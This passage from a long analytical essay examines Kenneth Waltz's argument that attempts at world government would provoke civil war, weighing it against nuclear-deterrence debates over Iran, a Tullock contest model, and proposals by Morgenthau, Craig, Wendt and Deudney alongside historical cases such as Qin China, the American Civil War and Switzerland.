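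A weaker version of the lesson is more convincing. It is hard to believe that Israel and the United States would have started a war by killing Iran's ruler if Iran had been known to be able to destroy Tel Aviv. Waltz thought nuclear weapons prevent large attacks of this kind.

Waltz's opponents consider how the same war might have gone if Iran had had nuclear weapons. The American Spectator's *A Strong Case Against a Nuclear Iran* calls it folly to trust the country's rulers to be rational under extreme stress. QOSHE's *Multipolarity and the End of Nuclear Stability* (2026) contrasts Waltz's essay with the fear behind the American and Israeli campaigns, that a nuclear Iran would dominate the region and control its energy routes. Iran's attempts to lower tensions in late 2024 suggest that its leaders could recognise danger and respond sensibly. Kahl's concern about smaller conflicts has more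 support. If the possibility of an Iranian bomb made the United States gentler with Iran's allies in 2023 and early 2024, an actual bomb might have protected them more.

Some writers would now accept an Iranian bomb, though without enthusiasm. Zala (2025), in *Could we live with a nuclear-armed Iran?*, answers "reluctantly, yes". Saha (2026), in *What If Iran Acquired the Nuclear Bomb?*, thinks managing a nuclear Iran could be more stable than continuing to bomb it, and that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's nuclear monopoly. Both arguments apply to an Iran with an established nuclear force. Its first few weapons would face the dangers of any small new force, and Iran has already lost a great deal to surprise attacks. The attackers killed the father of the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, and wounded Mojtaba himself. A nuclear-armed Iran under him would be an unusually hard test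 of Waltz's view that hatred seldom leads rulers to run great risks.

Other governments will also draw conclusions from the war. Saha expects Iran to be a warning even if it builds a bomb, because it has suffered military attacks as well as sanctions. He thinks Saudi Arabia would hesitate to follow because it would lose its new civilian nuclear agreement with the United States. That reasoning applies to countries that have good relations with the United States and could lose them. A government that expects the United States or one of its friends to attack it anyway might conclude that Iran's mistake was to advertise its progress and then stop just short of a bomb. If so, the next such government to seek a bomb will hide its programme better, and its enemies will have less time to decide whether to attack.

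## Why Waltz expected world government to lead to civil war

A world government could decide whether Iran may have nuclear weapons and enforce its decision on Iran, Israel and the United States, which no existing authority can do. If it also took charge of everyone's weapons, no country would need to bomb another's enrichment plants or rely on another's radar operators to recognise a false alarm. Waltz considered the idea in about two pages of *Theory of International Politics*, under the heading "The Virtues of Anarchy", and concluded that trying it would invite a war.

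Waltz accepted that states with no government above them run a high risk of war. But he thought people who deplore anarchy overlook the burdens of organisation that it spares them. An organisation has to do its job and also spend much of its effort keeping itself going. Its leaders tend to be good at holding a group together, whether or not they know much about the group's business. Waltz thought this was especially true of political leaders.

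### The argument step by step

Slightly rearranged, Waltz's reasoning goes like this:

1. To manage relations between states, a world government would at the very least have to control their armed forces.
2. Like a national government, it would also have to preserve itself. That sometimes means using force against parts that resist, because a government breaks down if large parts of it leave.
3. The states of the world have too little holding them together for a new central authority to raise the resources it would need.
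4. States will not hand over their defence unless the centre can protect them from one another. The stronger they are, and the more they fear each other, the more powerful the centre must be.
5. The more powerful the centre is, the more reason states have to fight for control of it.
6. The prospect of a world government is therefore "an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

In the book, Waltz mentions civil war straight after the point about resources, and makes the point about controlling the centre a few lines later. So he gives two ways world government could lead to civil war. Members could defy or leave a centre too weak to stop them, or they could fight for control of a strong one. He does not discuss a centre of moderate strength, which might hold its members together without being worth fighting over. Presumably he thought this was impossible while the members included great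 powers, because a centre able to restrain the United States could dominate almost everyone else.

The danger begins before any world government exists. A state that expects to hand over its army soon has reason to hide some of its weapons, seek allies and get its own people into key posts. But it will do this only if it takes the prospect seriously. No government today arms itself against the United Nations, because none expects it to become a world government. Waltz gave no estimate of how likely the war would be or how many people it would kill.

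His later work on nuclear weapons suggests another reason to expect a weak central government, though he did not draw the connection in 1979. He thought a state could easily hide ten bombs and that even a few surviving bombs would deter an attack. If so, a member that secretly kept a few bombs could deter a world government as well as it could deter a neighbour. The other members would know this, so they would be foolish to give up all their own bombs.

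### Fighting for control

Waltz did not put the struggle for control into mathematical form, but economists have a standard model of such contests, which they owe to Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much effort to spend, and loses that effort whether or not it wins. Its chance of winning equals its share of everybody's effort. If a rival spends x and all of them together spend X, that rival can expect to gain

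V(x/X) − x.

Each rival keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit. With n equal rivals, that point comes when each has spent V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend

V(n − 1)/n.

Suppose control of the world government is worth 100. Two equal rivals will spend a total of 50 fighting for it, five will spend 80, and nine will spend about 89. If the centre becomes twice as powerful and the prize doubles to 200, these totals also double. This illustrates Waltz's claim that rivals will struggle harder to control a more powerful centre.

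In the model so far, a losing rival loses only its effort. In a world government it might lose a great deal more. Waltz had observed in 1959 that any state could have peace at once by surrendering, and that few want peace that much. If a state loses L by living under a rival's control, it will fight over the whole difference between winning and losing, and the rivals' total effort rises to (V + L)(n − 1)/n. With five rivals, and V and L both at 100, total effort is 160, which is more than the prize is worth to the winner. Each rival can expect to end up 92 worse off than if nobody had proposed a world government. Each still competes, because staying out would mean certain subjection, a loss of 100. Even perfectly peaceable states could end up in this position simply because each feared what the others would do with the centre.

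The result assumes, among other things, that the rivals are evenly matched. If one of two rivals gets ten times as much from each unit of effort as the other, together they spend about 17 on a prize of 100, compared with 50 if they were equal. The weaker side doesn't try hard because it has little chance of winning, so the stronger side doesn't need to try hard either. A world with one dominant power might therefore form a government with less fighting, but that government would look a lot like the dominant power's empire.

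The model also treats all effort alike, whether people compete for a government by campaigning or by shooting. OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, put the cost of the 2024 American federal elections at about 16 billion dollars. The federal government spent about 6.8 trillion dollars that year. If control of even a tenth of that spending were an ordinary prize, the model implies that two equal parties would have spent about 340 billion dollars. They spent far less because the American constitution keeps V and L small. The winners could not simply take the money, had to leave the losers most of their rights, and would face another election in two or four years.

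A world constitution could try to do the same by guaranteeing each state its territory, its laws and a share in decisions. Waltz's fourth step makes this harder than it is within a country. A centre strong enough to protect Vietnam from China would have to be stronger than China, and anybody who gained full control of it could revoke the guarantees. The guarantees therefore depend heavily on whether that much power can be divided so that nobody could seize all of it. Waltz wrote as though it could not, but gave no argument for this.

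### Right, strength and freedom

Waltz thought a war inside a world government would also be harder to stop than a war between states. Two states fighting for advantage can settle for any agreement that lets both survive separately, but the parties to a civil war have to agree on how to live together. Rebels deny that the government has any right to rule, and a government cannot easily give up part of that right. Waltz concluded that people can more easily avoid bloody struggles over right where strength decides the outcome.

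Waltz took part of this argument from Immanuel Kant. In *Kant, Liberalism, and War* (1962), he explained Kant's view that a war cannot settle who is in the right, and that a peace treaty ends only one particular war, since each state remains the judge of its own cause. Kant saw this as a defect of anarchy and a reason to put states under law. By 1979 Waltz saw an advantage in it, because states have less reason to fight over questions of right if fighting can't settle them.

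Waltz also cited the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas, who remembered wartime conversations with Soviet soldiers about the idea that human struggles would become most bitter once everyone lived under the same social system, because rival sects would then be ready to destroy mankind for the sake of its greater happiness. Djilas knew how members of such a movement thought because he had belonged to one. His remark describes Waltz's fear well, but it isn't evidence that the fear would come true.

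The way wars end provides better evidence. The political scientist Barbara Walter found in 1997 that 55 per cent of the wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. She attributes the difference more to a lack of trust than to disputes over who is in the right. After a war between states, each side can go home and keep its army, but after a civil war the two sides must usually disarm and live under one government. Whoever disarms first is then at the other's mercy. Countries joining a world government would face the same problem, even if they agreed about who was in the right.

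Waltz drew too sharp a contrast between right and strength. States also fight over right, as Protestant and Catholic rulers did in the seventeenth century. In 2000, Waltz himself warned that democracies may go to war to make other countries democratic. He called crusades frightening because crusaders fight for righteous causes, "which they define for themselves and try to impose on others". And many civil wars are about land, money or jobs in the army, which the parties could in principle divide.

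In the same passage Waltz stated a general rule: "If freedom is wanted, insecurity must be accepted." Prichard (2024), in *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy*, reads the whole passage as a moral argument. On this reading, Waltz followed Kant in thinking that people can be free only inside states, so anything that keeps states from conquering each other, or from fighting over a common government, protects freedom. In his 1962 article Waltz had quoted Kant's principle that "no one may force anyone to be happy" by imposing his own idea of happiness, and called this the kernel of all liberalism. A world government run by one of Djilas's sects would break that principle everywhere, and people would have no other state to move to.

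Waltz's rule is about the freedom of states, but a state can be free when its people are not. North Korea's government answers to no one, while its people have hardly any freedom. A world government that limited what that government could do might make North Koreans freer. States can also be both free and secure. Canada has governed itself for generations and has seldom had to fear an invasion. Waltz's rule is most convincing for a country whose neighbours would like to control it and might do so through a world government, because that country would give up its independence without becoming much safer.

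### Deaths within states and between them

In 1959 Waltz wrote that anarchy breeds war among individuals and that "government establishes the conditions for peace". Twenty years later he stressed that violence also occurs under governments. He observed that most rulers in history have had to bear in mind that their subjects might rebel, and that the most destructive wars in the hundred years after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. Estimates of deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion ran as high as 20 million, and the American Civil War killed some 600,000 people. He also cited the five million Soviet citizens who died in Stalin's forced collectivisation and purges, and the six million Jews whom Hitler exterminated.

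Later research has raised most of these figures. Historians now usually estimate that the Taiping Rebellion killed 20 to 30 million people, mainly through hunger and disease, and some Chinese estimates of the population lost exceed 70 million. In 2011, the historian J. David Hacker compared American censuses and estimated that the Civil War caused about 750,000 deaths. In 2024, Joan Barceló and colleagues used complete census records and estimated 698,000. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, and that the total is about nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

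Waltz also missed what may be the worst case, the famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward between 1959 and 1961. It killed at least 15 million people and perhaps more than 40 million. Outsiders learned its scale only in the 1980s, after China published the results of a new census.

Of these cases, the Taiping Rebellion fits Waltz's argument best. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and set out to replace the ruling dynasty with a Heavenly Kingdom. His followers were fighting for control of the central government and also over who had the right to rule. The American South wanted to leave the United States, not to run it, but in large part because it risked losing control of the central government. Seven states declared their secession between Abraham Lincoln's election and his inauguration.

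Stalin and Mao caused millions of deaths while they were firmly in charge, when nobody was fighting a civil war over the government. These deaths are a reason to fear that a world government would be a tyranny, but they aren't evidence that setting one up would cause a war.

Hitler's killing of the Jews hardly belongs on the list. Fewer than 3 per cent of the victims were German Jews. The largest group were Polish, and Germany could murder them only because it had invaded Poland. A war between states made this mass murder possible, so the Holocaust counts at least as much against anarchy as against government.

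The period Waltz chose for comparing wars also favors his argument. It begins just after the Napoleonic wars and ends just before the First World War, so it leaves out both world wars. His statement about that century is true, but the First World War killed perhaps 15 to 20 million people and the Second at least 60 million. Those two wars were why so many people wanted a world government in the 1940s. They show only that anarchy can be terrible, which Waltz never denied. Still, a reader who knew only his list would think that wars within states were generally worse than wars between them.

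His comparison looks stronger at first for the years since 1945. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999, which killed about 3.3 million people in battle. They counted roughly 127 civil wars, which killed at least 16.2 million, five times as many. The median war between states lasted just under three months, and the median civil war lasted about six years.

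Wars between states killed about 133,000 people on average, and civil wars about 128,000. This comparison is slightly biased in Waltz's favour, because Fearon and Laitin's figure for civil wars includes some people who died outside battle. Civil wars killed more people in total in this period because there were five times as many of them. The ratio was this high partly because the great powers did not fight each other, which Waltz attributed to nuclear weapons.

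The balance can also change quickly. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted about 129,000 battle deaths worldwide in 2024, about 76,000 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. That one war between states killed more soldiers and civilians in battle than all civil wars combined, though reports from places such as Sudan probably miss many deaths.

Very large civil wars also tend to die down, as Clauset and colleagues found, while wars between states can keep growing. But most civil wars since 1945 have set a poor government against lightly armed rebels, whereas a world civil war could set America's former army against China's. The two armies would have much the same weapons as in an ordinary war between the two countries, perhaps including nuclear ones, so the death toll would probably be closer to a world war's than to an average civil war's. It might be worse than an ordinary war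 because neither side could simply go home afterwards.

Fearon and Laitin's data fit poorly with Waltz's older view that more diverse societies take more force to hold together. Once they accounted for how rich countries were, they found that ethnically and religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have civil wars. Poor countries with large populations and unstable governments were more at risk. A world government would be new and would have the largest population of any state. So Waltz may have been right to expect trouble, though diversity might not be the main reason.

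### Kant, Niebuhr and three separate claims

Opponents of world government tend to make three claims without separating them: that nobody can build one, that trying to build one would cause a war, and that it would be a tyranny. Waltz raised all three in the last chapter of his 1959 book, where he warned that people might find themselves "dying in the attempt to unite". He hardly explained why the attempt would be deadly until 1979.

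The fear of tyranny comes from Kant. In an essay of 1795, Kant argued that states should leave their lawless condition, as individuals had done by forming states. His argument seemed to lead to a world state, but he stopped short of proposing one. In his 1962 article, Waltz found two reasons for this. One was that individuals living without law may force each other to accept it, but a state already has a constitution, and other states have no right to interfere with it. Waltz suspected that Kant's main reason was the fear that a world state could easily become "a terrible despotism, stifle liberty, kill initiative, and in the end lapse ...".

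Kant also thought that a state could grow too large to protect its members. He proposed a voluntary union of states instead, which any of them could leave at any time. In 1797, he contrasted this union with the United States, which he took to be indissoluble because it rested on a political constitution. A little over sixty years later, eleven American states tried to secede, and the government kept them in by fighting the bloodiest war in the country's history. War between the states was still possible under a written constitution, but it took the form of a civil war.

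Waltz did not think Kant's voluntary union would work either. Kant had mocked the balance of power by comparing it to a house in a story by Swift, built in such perfect equilibrium that it fell down when a sparrow landed on it. Waltz replied that Kant's union would collapse just as easily, whenever one major state decided to ignore its rules. That left no remedy for war. Waltz concluded that Kant had shown lasting peace was possible, but that "its achievement remains an improbability".

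Prichard connects this reading of Kant directly with the 1979 passage. He points out that Waltz had written about Kant in an appendix to his doctoral dissertation, left it out of the 1959 book, and told interviewers in 1998 that he considered himself a Kantian. The connection is plausible, since both men thought a world state would end in disorder. But Kant expected the world state to fall apart after it had been built and had become a despotism, while Waltz expected states to start preparing to fight as soon as they saw one coming.

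The claim that nobody can build a world government owes more to Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian who wrote widely on foreign policy. In an October 1942 essay, reprinted in Providence (2017), Niebuhr divided planners of the post-war world into two schools. Idealists hoped that a new world organisation would end the old problems of politics. The historical school expected those problems to return in new forms each time people combined into a larger unit. Niebuhr agreed with the idealists that economically interdependent countries needed new political institutions.

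In *The Pillars of Peace* (1943), Niebuhr argued that a lasting peace would have to rest on agreement between the dominant powers, which for the next few decades meant Russia, Britain and the United States. By Waltz's reasoning, those were also the states most likely to fight over a world government. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), Niebuhr described a world community as mankind's "final possibility and impossibility". He thought history was driving people towards it but that they would never fully achieve it.

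Niebuhr put his objection most plainly in his 1949 article "The Illusion of World Government". He argued that governments cannot create a community by decree because they depend on one that already exists. People obey a government's police mostly out of habit, common loyalties and trust, and the world had too little of these. The third step of Waltz's 1979 argument, in which a new centre cannot raise the resources it needs, restates this point. Niebuhr also complained that most arguments for world government treated its being desirable as proof that it was achievable. Waltz made the same complaint about Robert Maynard Hutchins in 1959.

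Waltz reached Niebuhr's conclusion from a different starting point. He had classed Niebuhr among the writers who trace war to human nature, an explanation he thought inadequate. Niebuhr became less comfortable with his own position once hydrogen bombs existed. According to *Who's Afraid of Atomic Bombs?* (Grieve-Carlson, 2007), Niebuhr came to see that lasting peace logically required some sort of global state, but remained deeply pessimistic about anyone establishing one. Hans Morgenthau, the other leading American realist of the time, went further than Niebuhr in supporting a world state.

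Waltz's main addition in 1979 was an explanation of why the attempt to create a world government would itself cause a war. This warning is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can build one. If every government knew the project was hopeless, none would bother to fight over it. Both claims can be true only if governments mistakenly think a world state is coming. That could happen, but a war that depends on this mistake is less likely than Waltz suggests. The two claims also lead to different advice, because campaigning for a world government would be a harmless waste of time if it were merely impossible, but people ought to oppose an attempt that would start a war.

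None of Waltz's examples involves separate states trying to form a common government, so they do not directly test his claim that the attempt would cause a war. Ancient China comes somewhat closer, because separate states there did end up under one government. They had competed for more than two centuries in a system much like the one Waltz described, until one of them, Qin, conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin's ruler then collected weapons from the whole empire and melted them down into bells and statues. He died in 210 BC, rebellion broke out the next year, and the dynasty fell within four years of his death. The rebels then fought each other for the throne until 202 BC.

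The fall of Qin fits both Kant's and Waltz's arguments well, since a harsh central government collapsed and its subjects fought over what was left. But Qin had united China by conquest. A government its members had agreed to join might have had fewer enemies waiting for its ruler to die. And the winner of the civil war founded the Han dynasty, which governed most of the same territory, with one interruption, for about four hundred years.

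## Arguments that a world government could avoid civil war

Supporters of world government have challenged different parts of Waltz's argument. Some expect states to develop the common loyalties he thought they lacked. Others would give the central government too little power to be worth fighting over. Hans Morgenthau and Campbell Craig agree with Waltz that a world government would have to be powerful, but think nuclear weapons make one necessary anyway.

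### A monopoly on nuclear weapons

In 1947 Morgenthau called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster". Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles changed his mind. Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective disarmament would amount to setting up a world government, since nothing less could make sure that nobody had kept a bomb. By about 1960 he had concluded that the danger of nuclear war called for a world state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

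Morgenthau saw no way to create a world state during the Cold War. Like Waltz later, he saw that a world government would have to be stronger than either superpower, which neither would accept. He thought the two would have to settle their contest for power before they could disarm. The only shortcuts were for the United States to surrender or to conquer the Soviet Union, and he rejected both. The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls this position "tragic". According to Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Morgenthau also thought a world state would need a worldwide loyalty comparable to nationalism. The Cold War has since ended, and neither the United States nor Russia has offered to hand its weapons over to anyone, so the superpowers' rivalry was not the only obstacle.

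Craig has taken up Morgenthau's argument. He argues that a world government must take over every nuclear weapon and be able to stop anyone from building more. Otherwise it could not make a nuclear state obey, and sooner or later the two would fight or the government would collapse. Craig therefore wants a strong world government, whereas Waltz, who also feared that members would defy a weak one, concluded that they should not try to form one.

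Waltz's other fear is that states will fight for control of a strong central government. Control would be very valuable, because that government would have the only nuclear arsenal on earth. Craig hopes the great powers will agree in advance on a government that none of them dominates, because they all fear extinction. This might let a world state form without a war, but he does not explain what would stop a member from trying to seize the arsenal later. In an interview with E-International Relations, he accepts that world government looks like "a total impossibility", but thinks the alternative is to accept that deterrence will eventually fail.

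### The plans of 1946

Governments came closest to trying Craig's idea in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Early that year a committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an international agency to control atomic energy. The United States would gradually hand over its materials, plants and know-how to the agency. The advisers doubted that inspectors could catch cheating if each country ran its own plants, so they wanted the agency to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. To guard against capture, a danger Waltz wrote about more than thirty years later, they also wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that no government could get far ahead by seizing those on its territory.

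President Truman and his advisers found the plan too risky, especially after they learned that Soviet spies had stolen atomic secrets. Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a tougher version to the United Nations in June. The United States would keep its bombs until a full inspection system was working. The Security Council could punish any country caught with a bomb project, and no member could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union already had such a project, and Stalin knew that the Americans knew about it. His government proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up inspections. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

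Fear of cheating was a major cause of this failure. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee of Soviet compliance was not good enough. The problem would be worse today. If a nuclear state could be 99 per cent sure that each of the other eight was complying, and their decisions were independent, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one was cheating.

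The other difficulty was who would run the agency. Only the United States could have supplied most of the inspectors and the forces to punish violators, so Stalin saw the plan as disguised American rule. But Craig also says that Stalin would never have accepted even the milder Acheson–Lilienthal plan. We can't tell from this case whether a more neutral agency would have had a chance.

The events of 1946 support Waltz's view that states will not give up their weapons to a centre they do not trust, but give less support to his prediction that states would prepare for a civil war. The Soviet Union refused to join the proposed agency and carried on building its bomb. The agency was never created, and nobody fought for control of it. Waltz could answer that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever thought the agency likely enough to fight over.

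Some individuals did call for war. According to Deudney, the American writer James Burnham wanted the United States to destroy the Soviet Union before losing its nuclear monopoly, and then form a world government. Craig's essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) adds that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war against the Soviet Union for the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* attributes to Rousseau the worry that the evils committed on the way to a world government would outweigh its benefits. Burnham's and Russell's proposals are good examples of what he feared, though no government adopted them.

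### Abolishing the weapons without a government

States might also try to eliminate nuclear weapons while remaining independent. This would avoid a civil war over a central government, because there would be no central government. Sagan defended the idea in The National Interest in 2010. He argued that the real choice was between a world without nuclear weapons and one with many more nuclear states, since countries without the bomb would help stop its spread only if they saw the nuclear states disarming.

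Sagan accepted that someone would have to check for cheating and punish it. He expected former nuclear states to take this more seriously than nuclear states do now, because large arsenals make today's nuclear states complacent about newcomers. The major powers would have to be ready to enforce the ban on nuclear weapons with conventional forces. Each former nuclear state would also keep the ability to rebuild its weapons, so any state that cheated would know that others could rearm too. Sagan called this a latent form of deterrence, and thought missile defences could give the other states time to respond.

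Waltz answered in The National Interest that deterrence had already proved to be the alternative to world government. He argued that any sensible government would cheat on a ban, because nuclear weapons are easy to hide and others might be cheating too. If one state came to fear for its survival, there would be a "mad scramble to rearm". He doubted that other states would use conventional weapons to attack a major state that revealed it had secretly rebuilt a considerable arsenal. Sagan replied that disarmament would be negotiated and slow, and that new technology could make compliance easier to check.

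Waltz's question is hard to answer if the cheat already has a large arsenal. Other states could rebuild their weapons, as Sagan suggests, but the cheat would have a monopoly for some months. Waltz had argued that nuclear threats seldom change the status quo, so a state might gain less by cheating than he implies here. But the United States used its monopoly against Japan in 1945, and few governments would want to rely on a cheat being more restrained.

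### Could states develop a common loyalty?

Waltz thought the world's states had too little in common for a new central government to raise the resources it would need. Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, thinks the missing loyalty will develop. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guesses that a world state will exist within 100 to 200 years.

Wendt's world state would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but countries could keep their own cultures, economies and politics. They could even keep their armies, as long as a common authority could order those armies to act together against an attacker.

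He argues that people and states want recognition as well as safety. They want others to accept that they have rights, so that nobody may simply kill or conquer them. Those who do not get recognition struggle for it, and under anarchy they can do so by force. Meanwhile states compete to build better weapons, which makes the fighting more and more costly. Wendt describes five stages, each of which fails to give everyone secure recognition until the last:

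1. States treat one another as enemies without rights. Strong ones conquer weak ones, who later break away unless their conquerors treat them as equals. Evenly matched states wear each other out and eventually accept each other's existence.
2. States recognise each other's independence but still fight limited wars. As these wars become more destructive, people grow less willing to die in them.
3. States settle their disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help if a government turns aggressive.
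4. All states promise to defend each other, but any of them can still leave, rearm and attack.
5. A common authority can enforce the promise, and this makes it a world state.

The world may skip stages or slip back, as Wendt thinks it did in the Second World War. But he expects that states which recognise each other's rights will increasingly see themselves as members of one group. This answers Waltz's point about resources, because the loyalty would already exist by the time the central government needed it. Losing control of the government would also be less dangerous, because a state with secure rights would have less to fear from a rival.

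Wendt considers three objections. The first is Kant's fear of despotism. Wendt replies that people denied equal recognition would keep struggling, so a despotic world state would not last. That may be true in the long run, but a despotism could do great harm first. The second objection is nationalism, which Wendt argues helps his case, because peoples who have won recognition as nations can then agree to join something larger. The third is that a group may not be able to have an identity without outsiders. Wendt points out that modern Germany defines itself partly against its Nazi past, and thinks a world state could define itself against the age of wars.

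One objection to Wendt, published by the World Government Research Network, is that people in a world state would have "nothing to kill or die for". If so, a world civil war would be unlikely. But Wendt expects people to keep struggling over new kinds of recognition, and law might not always keep those struggles peaceful.

The weakest part of Wendt's theory is the move from the fourth stage to the fifth, because great powers have the least to gain from it. He expects that as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups, great powers will become less safe and eventually prefer a world state. But he also accepts that mutual deterrence can lead states to prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as it did in the Cold War. If Waltz is right that even small nuclear forces keep states safe, the spread of such weapons would make a world state less attractive to everyone.

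Wendt also cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 countries today. But many of those communities disappeared through conquest, so the decline doesn't show that the rest of the process would be peaceful.

Shannon and Wendt (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, debated whether a theory that a world state is inevitable leaves room for human choice. Wendt had said in 2003 that people would still choose how and when to reach a world state. He recognised that some might use its supposed inevitability to justify war against those who resisted. He also advised governments to get the best deal they could in the emerging world constitution. Governments that took this advice would be starting the competition for control that Waltz feared, although they might compete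 by negotiation.

### Leaving little to capture

Waltz argued that a more powerful centre gives states more reason to fight for control of it. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, would leave the centre as little power as possible, and argues that a world government need not be a world state. In the past, states usually formed when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours. Nuclear weapons have blocked that route because they make it easy to destroy a rival but hard to conquer one. States have also united against outside enemies, but the world has none. Deudney therefore expects any world government to grow out of agreements in which states restrain one another.

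In his 2024 chapter he proposes a union limited to nuclear weapons and related technology. Members would dismantle all their deployed weapons, count the world's plutonium and enriched uranium, stop making plutonium and limit enrichment. No country could keep weapons ready to fire, and ideally no international body would have more than a minimal capacity for violence. Each member would keep the means to rebuild its weapons at heavily protected sites, which would be alike in every country and open to monitoring by the others. Several authorities would have to approve any use of the weapons. Members would write matching limits into their constitutions, courts could try leaders who broke the rules, and any member could leave.

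Under this plan, states would rely for protection on having time to notice a threat and respond to it, so they would not need a powerful centre. There would also be much less to fight over. In the earlier example of five equal rivals, if the prize for winning and the penalty for losing both fell from 100 to 10, the rivals' total effort would fall from 160 to 16.

Some power would have to remain at the centre, but dividing it can make it harder to seize. Suppose the union needs the approval of five officials to act, and an ambitious state has a one in five chance of controlling each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of controlling all five is about one in 3,000. But if each honest official has a one in five chance of refusing in a real emergency, all five will agree only about a third of the time. Requiring only three votes works better, because the union then acts in about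 94 per cent of emergencies and the chance of capture is about 6 per cent.

This partly answers Waltz, who wrote as though nobody could divide so much power safely. However, the chances of each official giving in are unlikely to be independent, since a state able to bribe or threaten one could probably reach others. The state with the strongest army might also ignore the vote.

Deudney also argues that a world government would be less likely than a national one to become a tyranny. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* explains that rulers often use foreign threats to justify conscription, high taxes and repression, and that a world government would have no foreign enemies. But it would still have to look for hidden bombs, and it could use that endless search to justify a great deal of spying and policing.

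Because members would have the right to leave, the union would not have to fight a war to keep them, as the United States did in 1861. But a member could leave to rearm, and the others would then want to rebuild their own weapons. If they all succeeded, the world would return to the nuclear anarchy that Waltz thought fairly safe. The transition would be dangerous, though, because every country's new force would be small and vulnerable at first.

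Craig's main objection is that Deudney's union would amount to American rule, because only the United States could pay for it, staff it and stop countries from secretly rearming. In 2012, Deudney and John Ikenberry called for American power to support the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig expects Russia and China to reject a union with that purpose, as Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. If they stayed out, the members would have to keep nuclear weapons to deter them, and the union would become one more armed bloc. He also asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the union.

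Deudney's 2024 chapter contains some possible replies to Craig, though it does not answer him directly. The members would hold similar facilities and watch each other, so the union would depend less on American inspectors. Countries that have already signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons could start parts of the union themselves. Deudney also points out that Mikhail Gorbachev, as Soviet leader, called for eliminating all nuclear weapons and making the United Nations much stronger. This is some evidence against the idea that only liberal states will accept such plans, though Gorbachev was liberalising his country at the time. In 2016 Deudney called the United States a major obstacle to reforming the world order, so he is unlikely to have been counting on it to lead.

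It is unclear from these replies who would act against a powerful member that cheated. But Craig's objection applies even more strongly to his own world state, which would have the only nuclear arsenal. If the great powers could agree on who should control that arsenal, they could probably agree on Deudney's union.

### What happened when states united

The United States is Deudney's main historical model. In 1787 delegates drafted a constitution that let a new central government tax people and raise an army. All thirteen states had joined by 1790 without fighting each other, so states that expect to come under a stronger central government do not always prepare for war. The constitution gave small states as many senators as large ones and let the states keep their militias. It also gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of their slaves. The states had recently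 fought Britain together and still had reason to fear it.

The central government was still small in 1860, with an army of about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million, but this did not prevent a civil war. Slaveholders had held the presidency for about 50 of the previous 72 years. Then Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery, won without the electoral votes of any slave state. Southern leaders feared what a government they no longer controlled might eventually do to slavery. Members of a union may therefore fight over even a weak central government if it can decide one question that matters enough to them. Deudney's union would leave slavery, religion and most other matters alone, but its members might feel as strongly about nuclear weapons as the South did about slavery.

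Switzerland is closer to what Waltz predicted. In the 1840s it was a loose league of cantons, and its liberals, most of them Protestant, wanted a stronger central government. Seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance in 1845. In 1847 a majority of the cantons ordered them to dissolve it, and they refused. The war lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. The majority had more troops, and their commander, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, ordered them to spare civilians and the wounded. The constitution of 1848 created a stronger government but left schools and churches largely to the cantons, and Switzerland has not had a civil war since. Waltz was right about the cause of the fighting in this case, but the war was very small and produced a lasting government.

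The members of the European Union have never fought each other. Wendt thinks the Union is not far from being a world state on a regional scale, but it does not control its members' armies. In 1952, six countries signed a treaty to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Craig notes in his 2008 essay that the Union could not stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq. It also could not keep Britain as a member, and did not use force to try. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left in 2020.

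Waltz argued in 1979 that Western European countries could cooperate more easily because the superpowers had taken over responsibility for their security. They did not need a strong European government for protection because the United States already provided it, but a world government would have no outside protector.

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues compared groups of countries that had merged with groups that had stayed separate. They were looking for "security communities", whose members are confident that they will settle their disputes without war. The United States was a merged security community, and the United States and Canada together formed an unmerged one. They found that unmerged communities were somewhat easier to set up and preserve. Norway and Sweden, for example, got on better after they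 ended their union in 1905.

Countries on good terms have less reason to merge, so this comparison may exaggerate the advantage of staying separate. Still, it supports Waltz's doubts about merging and suggests that states can have a secure peace without a common government or nuclear weapons. An essay on E-International Relations describes a later example, in which the leaders of Argentina and Brazil, rivals with nuclear programmes, built trust in the 1980s and gave up any attempt to build a bomb. Neither had a nuclear weapon to hide, which made it much easier for them to trust each other than it would be for India and Pakistan.

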